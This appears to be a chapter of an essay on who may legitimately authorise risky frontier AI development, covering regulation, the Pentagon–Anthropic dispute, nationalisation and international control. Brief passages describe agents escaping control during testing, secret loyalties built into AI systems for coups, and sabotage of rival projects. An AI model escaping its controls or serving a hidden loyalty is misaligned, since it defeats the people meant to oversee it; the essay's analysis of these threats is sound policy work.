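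A company is easier to stop than a nuclear state, because its own government could shut it down without starting a war. This advantage of private development would disappear if the government ran the project and answered to nobody else. But the government mostly didn't use this power in 2026, when OpenAI decided for itself whether to stop training and when to resume.

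## What changes when a state supervises private AI developers

A government that could stop a dangerous project but doesn't may seem to have allowed it. Governments also charter companies, accept their voluntary promises, require audits, issue licences, buy their products and sometimes compel them to supply those products. The more involved a government becomes, the more plausibly a company can claim to act with public authority. But some kinds of involvement give the state more power over the company without authorising the risk the company creates.

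### Silence as permission

In most free countries, people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Nobody needed a legislature's approval to sell the first telephones. Legislators have had plenty of warning about AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. Congress created no such agency. OpenAI could argue that it asked for supervision, the public's representatives declined to provide it, and it was therefore entitled to carry on.

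If a legislature has not prohibited a company from training a model, the company is legally free to do so, which means only that nobody can punish it for training the model. Adultery is also legal in many places, and nobody thinks the legislature has authorised it. Inaction is also poor evidence of what a legislature wants. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a licensing law could fail even if a majority of senators favoured it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that it did not mean to leave the companies alone.

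Silence can express consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they know what he is proposing, know that he will take silence as agreement, and lose little by objecting. No AI company has put such a question to a legislature. If one announced that it would train a particular model, with a stated chance of catastrophe, unless Congress objected by March, and Congress knowingly let the date pass, its silence would come closer to consent than it does now.

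In February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. If he is right that governments have a duty to stop the companies, their failure to do so cannot make the gamble permissible, just as a night watchman who sleeps through a burglary does not give the burglar permission to steal.

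Russell is fairly sympathetic to the executives because he believes that each of them wants to disarm, but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone. This pressure from investors may reduce the executives' blame, and it is a good reason for governments to act first. It does not give the companies authority to put the public at risk, because investors have no more right to do that than executives do.

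### What a corporate charter grants

Even a government that has said nothing about AI has given AI companies legal protections by chartering them as corporations. The political theorist David Ciepley argues in "Beyond Public and Private" (2013) that a corporation is more than a contract among its owners, because no contract could give it some of its most important features. Founders can agree to pool their money, but their agreement can't stop a stranger injured by the business from suing them personally, or a founder's own creditors from seizing part of the business's assets. Only the state can impose such rules on outsiders, and it does so by granting a charter. Ciepley therefore calls corporations "franchise governments".

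An AI company's corporate charter does not give it public authority, though charters once conferred some. Charles II's charter of 1661 let the East India Company make war on non-Christian rulers, and early American legislatures chartered companies one at a time to build a particular bridge or canal. Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, now grants a charter for any lawful purpose to almost anyone who files the form and pays the fee, without considering whether the company's products might kill people.

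By chartering a company, the state becomes partly responsible for what the company does. Because of limited liability, someone who invests $10,000 in a company can lose no more than $10,000, even if the company does $50 billion of damage that it cannot pay for. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should cover such damage in proportion to their holdings, so that the owner of 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall. States have not adopted this idea for ordinary companies. But because the state protects investors from the claims of strangers the company injures, it is hardly interfering in a purely private matter when it imposes safety conditions on the company.

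### Conditions for passing on authority

A legislature that wants to let a company run a civilisation-scale risk should require at least the safeguards of a power of attorney. A woman who uses one to let her nephew manage her money signs a document that says what he may do, can have someone check the accounts, and can cancel the arrangement. Similarly, the state should grant permission through a public enactment that states a limit on the risk. Somebody independent of the company should verify that the risk is within the limit, and a public body should be able to revoke the permission. That body should also give reasons that the people at risk can challenge.

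The law must be enacted publicly, because Attlee's committee could have met all the other conditions in private and British citizens would still have had no part in the decision. It must also limit how much risk companies may impose. A law that only allowed companies to develop "safe" AI would let them decide what counts as safe, and Aaronson and Häggström already disagree about whether a 2% chance of extinction is tolerable. Someone independent must check the risk, because otherwise a company could meet the limit by underestimating it.

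Authority is delegated only if it can be revoked. Otherwise it is surrendered, which was Dahl's complaint about nuclear weapons. The power to revoke has to be usable before each dangerous step. People also need a way to challenge the regulator, who might be careless or too friendly with the industry. In the United States, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask for a hearing and then take the decision to court.

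These conditions are stricter than most industries have to accept, but mistakes in those industries leave somebody able to correct the rules. A legislature could meet all the conditions and still choose a reckless limit, because they establish only that the decision belonged to the public. Even then, a national law could pass on to developers only the authority that the nation had, which does not include authority over a farmer in Kenya.

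### The nuclear regulator's safety goals

In August 1986, after the Three Mile Island accident and several years of debate and public comment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals for reactors. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal for people within ten miles limited the risk of fatal cancer from a plant to 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

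Nobody can check such small risks by counting deaths, so the regulator also uses targets for events that could lead to deaths. The chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000 a year. Engineers estimate these chances by working through the ways an accident could happen. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 30 years, both backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases operators fail to restore power in time. The chance of core damage by this route is 1 in 300,000 a year. The engineers add up the chances for all the routes they can think of and compare the total with the target.

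By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and at least five had melted down, about one for every 2,900 reactor-years. That is more than three times the target rate in American safety goals, although four of the five meltdowns happened in other countries. The goals are also aims rather than strict licence conditions. They are still a public body's judgement of how safe reactors need to be, and a citizen who disagrees knows what to object to.

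Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace limits on acceptable risk to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. He also held that technologists in a democracy should only estimate the risk, and that letting experts decide what risk is acceptable is a mark of autocracy. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over this decision because governments have not agreed on any limits. They regard the existential risks of AI as speculative, but someone who takes those risks seriously has even more reason to share their objection to letting the companies decide.

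### What a limit for AI would need

If a regulator copied the 0.1% rule, an AI project could impose on each person an annual risk of death of at most 5 in 10 million. The 1% project from the swap test would impose 20,000 times that risk if it ran for a year. But the rule has the same fault as the earlier per-person threshold, because it ignores whether everyone would die together.

Dutch guidelines for hazardous factories become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. They set a maximum yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills at least ten people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills at least a hundred. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore requires the chance to be a hundred times smaller. For eight billion deaths, the same formula gives about 1 in 64 sextillion, which no company could demonstrate. A legislature would have to choose a limit for extinction directly,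 and would probably do better to debate whether it should be one in a million or one in a billion than to derive it from rules for chemical plants.

It would be much harder to show that an AI model meets the limit than that a reactor does. Reactor engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, and they know the physical steps between a stuck valve and a melted core. An AI regulator could count early warnings, such as the more than 80 times that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. But nobody knows what fraction of such events could become catastrophic, or by what steps, so the regulator could not use the count to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

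A numerical limit on risk might still be useful as a burden of proof, though critics could fairly say that it gives a false impression of precision. The company would have to persuade an independent body that the risk was below the limit, and if nobody could tell, the body would refuse permission. In the meantime, the body could set conditions that are easier to check, such as requiring that outside testers fail to break out of the company's test environment before training continues. These conditions would not prove that the model was safe, but a public body would at least have chosen them.

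### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, internal teams check that the monitoring works, outside auditors assess both, and an independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

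These would be useful precautions, but they do not transfer any public authority. Congress passed no law, and the pact sets no limit on risk and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The audits are the closest it comes to verification, and the auditors report their findings to the company's own directors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells AI audits.

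The Accord may matter more in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A judge might hold a developer negligent for skipping an audit that its competitors had promised. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that a new federal task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

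### Audit laws and the European duties

A legislature can turn such promises into duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers choose their own thresholds for acting on such risks. Illinois SB 315 is one step further up the scale because it relies on outside audits.

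An audit law's effect depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the company wrote the standard, the auditor can only confirm that the company kept its own promises. For authority to pass from the company to the state, a statute would also have to set the limit on risk and let a public body stop a developer that exceeded it. Illinois could do that for companies that operate there, but it has fewer than 13 million residents, so it would be deciding on behalf of about 0.16% of humanity.

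The European Union's AI Act goes further than a law that only requires audits. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them and give information to the businesses that use them. If a model's capabilities create what the act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. An official code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. It covers loss of control and help with biological weapons, among other dangers, and generally calls for independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

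Under the code, however, developers write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. They must justify the criteria and hold back if a model fails them, but neither the act nor the code sets a numerical limit like the nuclear regulator's 5 in 10 million. The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes, and most research before release. A research model that a company never intended to sell, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, could therefore fall largely outside the act.

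| Condition | US reactor licence | White House Accord | Audit law with no public limit | EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public enactment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stated limit on risk | Numerical goals, set by the regulator | None | Set by the company | Criteria written by the company |
| Independent verification | Regulator's inspectors | Auditors who report to the company's board | Outside auditors | AI Office and outside evaluators, with exceptions |
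| Power to revoke | Regulator can close the plant | None | None, unless the statute adds one | Can restrict or recall a model in Europe, but not stop training elsewhere |
| Reasons open to challenge | Public hearings and courts | None | Depends on what the auditors publish | Courts for the companies; summaries for the public |

The European duties come closest, mainly because the AI Office can demand changes whether or not the company agrees, and can also impose fines. They still leave the central decision to the developer. A licensing system would require the company to get a public body's approval before it began, and that body would have to state how much risk it was accepting.

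### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also get involved as a customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how such a relationship broke down between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

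In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

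Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and bar it from working with the department's contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law dates from the Korean War and lets the president make companies put government orders first. The threats were hard to reconcile, since applying the label implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the act would have implied that it was essential.

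Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Hegseth's negotiator emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

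### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism of the government, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the judge stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

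The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government.

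FASCSA covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The court relied on evidence that Claude had refused some requests at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought this statute also required malicious intent.

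The evidence looks rather weak. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The California judge also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to using Claude in the operation in question. The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The California judge attributed its actions to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority in Washington attributed them to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

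On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures.

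### A company's veto and a company's refusal

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". That is a good principle, because a company that can choose which lawful operations its products may support has some influence over defence policy that nobody voted to give it. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. One Pentagon official also claimed that Anthropic had expected officers to phone for permission whenever they wanted an exception to its restrictions. If so, a general might have had to wait for an executive's approval in the middle of an operation.

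Anthropic can reply that refusing to take part in something does not stop others from doing it. In 1996 Motorola said it would try to keep its components out of anti-personnel landmines. The United States could still make mines, and nobody accused Motorola of taking control of the army. A supplier that can share the blame for a killing needs to be free to refuse. The "all lawful uses" clause would not have solved the problem, because part of Anthropic's complaint was that the law had not caught up with the technology.

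Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends mostly on whether the government can use another supplier. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors, so it is hard to believe that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from doing anything. The argument that a refusal is a veto would be much stronger if only one company had a model that could stop an attack. Its refusal would then decide the policy, and the state might be justified in compelling it to help. Even then, a president should need a law that clearly allows this. When Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

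The Pentagon was therefore entitled to insist on its terms and to buy from another company if Anthropic refused them, which Anthropic was entitled to do. The attempt to stop unrelated businesses from dealing with Anthropic is much harder to defend, because the military could get its AI from another company without doing this.

### Who authorised the model

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about what the military could do with Claude once it was built, not about the risk of building it. Whichever side had given way, Anthropic would still have decided which model to train next and how dangerous it could be. Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have let the government decide how to use Claude, but not whether to create it.

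The Strategist sums up the Pentagon's position as letting the company build the AI and the state decide how to use it. It calls this defensible for now, but argues that as AI spreads through civil life, the stakes will become too high for governments to act only as customers and occasional regulators. Being a customer may also make a government a worse regulator, because a military that depends on a company's models has a reason to want the next one quickly. Agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, within weeks of the order to stop using the company's products.

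At the Washington hearing, one of the judges who later ruled for the government called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The law lets the Pentagon keep a model out of its systems partly on the grounds that nobody can predict what it will do. No American agency can refuse permission to train such a model because it might endanger everyone else.

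## What changes when a state or an international body owns the project

If no American agency can refuse permission for a dangerous training run, the government could instead own the project. Nationalisation, the transfer of ownership or full control of a company or industry to the state, would make taking the risk a public decision. Whether this would make the decision more legitimate, or the world safer, depends on whom the new owner answers to and what it does with the project.

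### Public monopoly, private contractors

The United States nationalised atomic energy a year after Hiroshima. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium needed for bombs). Nobody else could own a plant able to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The act also made it illegal to make an atomic weapon without the commission's authorisation, and the commission itself could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

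But the commission could hire companies to run its plants if their contracts required them to report on their work, admit inspectors frequently and follow its safety and security rules. The president decided at least once a year how much material to produce. General Electric took over the plutonium plant in Washington state from DuPont in 1946, and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge. Contractors still manage all three nuclear weapons laboratories. A partnership of two university systems and Battelle, a non-profit research company, manages Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary manages Sandia.

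Governments normally authorise nuclear projects, and private companies supply them. The contrast between the government's bomb and the companies' AI is therefore accurate about who makes the decisions, but private companies do the work in both cases.

Congress later loosened the monopoly by allowing private reactors in 1954 and giving up the government's automatic title to fissile material in 1964, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile. The U.S. Code's *Production facilities* section still makes the government the exclusive owner of plants that produce such material, apart from licensed plants and a few other exceptions.

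Nationalising AI would be much harder than nationalising nuclear technology was in 1946. The US government already owned nearly everything important then, because it had paid for the Manhattan Project. Congress promised fair compensation to private owners of fissile material and of the patents it revoked, but there was little to compensate. By contrast, investors now value Anthropic alone at about $2 trillion.

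The act also imposed severe secrecy. Anyone who revealed restricted data with reason to believe it would be used against the United States faced up to ten years in prison, and a jury could recommend death for someone who meant to injure the country. Employees of AI companies now warn the public about their own companies, sometimes after resigning, and a similar law for AI could make some of those warnings a crime.

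### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He doubts that a start-up could stop China from stealing its models, and thinks that a technology with such military power needs a chain of command. He also argues that a secure lead over China would leave time to slow down for safety at the critical moment. He expects the companies, rather than civil servants, to train the models, working for the government much as defence contractors do. This is close to how the US ran its nuclear programme under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

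Spencer Ackerman, a journalist on the American left, wants nationalisation for nearly opposite reasons. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and argues that the public should seize the companies without paying for them. He is appalled that an Anthropic researcher can put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and carry on developing it. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

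That law probably wouldn't be enough, because Congress let the law's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Ackerman could answer that nobody should own a power to endanger everyone, and Feldman's argument supports him to the extent that the decision should be public. But a licensing law could take that decision away from the owners without taking their shares.

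Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a more conditional proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They cite America's history of fostering space and telecommunications technology for the public good, and hope public ownership would align AI with democratic values. Investors have since welcomed Anthropic to the stock market, so the condition hasn't been met for that company.

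Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, has expressed some sympathy for state ownership of AI projects. Fortune (2026) noted that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had raised the prospect of the government nationalising an AI laboratory. On 28 February 2026, someone asked Altman about this in a public question session on X. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports that he had thought about it but said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He reportedly also said that it might be better for a government project to build such AI. If he believes that, it raises the question of why his company should go ahead in the meantime.

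The best argument for public ownership may be that it gives the government information. Australia learned about OpenAI's breach of its health statistics twelve weeks late, from an email. A government that owned the project could have its own staff working inside it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) accepts that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI began to improve very quickly, and compares relying on it to managing a military campaign by issuing regulations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) But he suggests that officials could work inside a private company instead. Even when the government owns a project, its officials do not always tell the public's representatives what they know, as Truman discovered when he was a senator.

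### Concentrated power and rival states

Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that under government ownership officials would instead choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation could deal with the problems better.

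This is a good argument about ordinary software, but for a project that might kill everyone, slower innovation is partly a benefit. Thierer would also have to show that the lost progress matters more than the lower risk. His worry about freedom is harder to answer. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, shares it, warning that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

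Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coups have always needed many helpers, since soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the country running. Their ability to refuse is the check that Scarry thought nuclear weapons had removed from war. If AI systems could do these jobs, a few people might be able to seize power without such helpers. Leaders could openly make the systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most powerful system to itself.

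A single national project makes a coup easier, because nobody outside the project has a comparable AI system to detect or resist the plot. Hadshar and Davidson gave this as a main reason for tentatively opposing merging Western AI efforts into one project. A company's chief executive could also attempt a coup, but would start without an army and under a government's authority, whereas a president who controlled the only advanced AI project would already command the army.

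Congress could reduce this danger by splitting control between several agencies, requiring a record of every instruction to the system, and giving judges and opposition legislators access to those records. These safeguards would have to work against the president who commands the project, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging because the president can still order a nuclear launch alone.

Other countries would also react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one state's bid for dominance in AI threatens its rivals, who would be at its mercy if it succeeded and may suffer along with everyone else if it lost control of its AI. They therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. The paper argues that this threat could deter reckless projects, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack,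 but sabotage could also start a war.

One country's monopoly on the atomic bomb can encourage others to build their own, as happened after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This ended most of the wartime cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb. Five months later, Prime Minister Attlee's committee decided that Britain would make its own. The act was not the only reason, but American secrecy had made it harder for Britain to rely on the United States.

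A rival state may not care much who formally owns a project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the largest companies' efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, and a Chinese general might see them the same way. If so, nationalisation would add less to the race than its opponents fear. But a president who announced it as a plan to defeat China would probably remove any doubt that the project was aimed at China.

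### A stake in the company

The government could buy or receive shares in AI companies instead of taking them over. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its equity. According to Lichtenberg, Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months, and in June Trump said that the government might take stakes in several AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, imposing a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI firms, payable in shares. The shares would go into a fund with votes, board seats and dividends for the public.

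If a company is worth $1 trillion, 5% of it is worth $50 billion, or about $144 for each person in the United States. If a life is valued at $1 million, as in the threshold model, that would compensate each of them for a risk of death of about 1 in 7,000. Someone in Kenya would get nothing. A small stake without special voting rights also leaves management to decide what to train.

A government that regulates a company it partly owns has a conflict of interest. If it holds a 5% stake and a launch would add $200 billion to the company's value, blocking the launch would cost the government $10 billion. The US government already has a similar conflict, though, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake may matter more for political reasons, since a president who has boasted about the public's shares will not want his regulator to reduce their value.

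The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands shows how seriously a state's interest in revenue can conflict with its duty to protect the public. The Dutch state owned 40% of the partnership that extracted the gas and, including taxes, received most of the profits. Extraction caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of homes. After a strong earthquake in August 2012, the state's mining inspectorate advised the government to cut production as quickly as possible. The government commissioned studies instead, and production rose in 2013. Ten years later, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state and the oil companies had put revenue before the safety of residents.

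Kalash proposes to reduce the conflict by putting the shares in a separate public fund with limited or no voting rights. The ministry that regulates AI would not control the fund, and the company would get no immunity from competition or liability law. These rules would help prevent favouritism, and America's nuclear history supports keeping these roles separate. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split these jobs between two agencies in 1974.

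For civilisation-scale risk, however, control matters more than money, and Kalash's passive stake would give citizens some of the money but no power to stop the project. A "golden share" carries a veto over certain decisions but little or no profit. Lichtenberg cites an estimate from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies. Some of these stakes are golden shares. A golden share in an AI developer could let a public body veto a training run without giving it any financial reason to approve one. The body would still need expert staff and a stated limit on risk. A licensing law could give it the same veto over every developer.

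### China's private developers

China shows how much power a state can have over companies it does not own. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. Yet since August 2023, rules have required companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public to make content reflect "core socialist values". Companies must also register many of these services with the internet regulator after a security assessment. The Communist Party has committees inside large private firms. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

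The Chinese government can also stop a company quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest up to then. An American president would find it much harder to stop a training run on his own authority.

China's leaders could use this power to protect people from dangerous AI, but they have used it more visibly to control information and discipline businessmen. Chinese citizens cannot vote them out. By Feldman's test, their permission for the 1% project would therefore add nothing to a developer's authority. China has a strong power to halt projects but lacks the public authority that is supposed to justify it. The elected government of the United States has not given itself this power.

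Neither arrangement gives a say to people abroad. Two older ideas, international ownership and shares that anyone can buy, might do so.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its board of consultants. Robert Oppenheimer sat on the board and supplied many of the plan's ideas.

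The board started from the weakness of a simple ban. A country could say that a plant was for electricity, and inspectors would have to prove that the country intended to make bombs. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police, so the inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting. The board therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that could produce plutonium for weapons, and would do its own research. Countries and companies could carry out safer activities under licence.

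If an international authority owned all enrichment plants, cheating would be easier to recognise, because any country that ran its own plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants on theirs and time to respond.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch proposed an authority much like the board's, but added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy the weapons first. It also expected a Western majority to control the authority, which would have owned mines and plants on Soviet soil.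 In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini while the talks continued. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

International control of atomic energy may never have had a chance. Stalin already had a bomb project and probably would not have stopped it for any offer the Americans could make. But Congress had at least left room for an agreement. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, any provision that conflicted with a later international arrangement would cease to apply, so an international monopoly could have replaced the national one.

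An AI version of Baruch's plan would probably focus on computer chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to uranium. An international authority might own every data centre large enough to train the most capable models and ban any others of that size. But these centres also run banks, shops and scientific research, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The authority would therefore have to own much of the world's computing power or keep lowering the size limit for other centres. As in Baruch's plan, the leading country would also be asked to give up its lead before it could be sure that others would comply.

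Bostrom adds that an international laboratory with staff from many countries would struggle to protect its models from theft, and would not by itself stop other projects. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that some people propose as a model for AI, gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and the Soviet Union set up a rival system. Governments would also need to agree to ban other projects, and if they could agree on that, they might not need to build the dangerous AI at all. The board of 1946 had a better reason for joint ownership, because it hoped that atomic power would be a great benefit and doubted that inspectors could do their job without doing research themselves.

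International ownership would give the Kenyan farmer her best claim to a say, since her government would help control the project. Her say would be indirect, and people in dictatorships might not have one. She might also find it hard to hold the international body responsible for any harm it caused. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, American courts dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 for not doing enough about the epidemic, but never gave the victims the compensation they sought.

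### Open Global Investment

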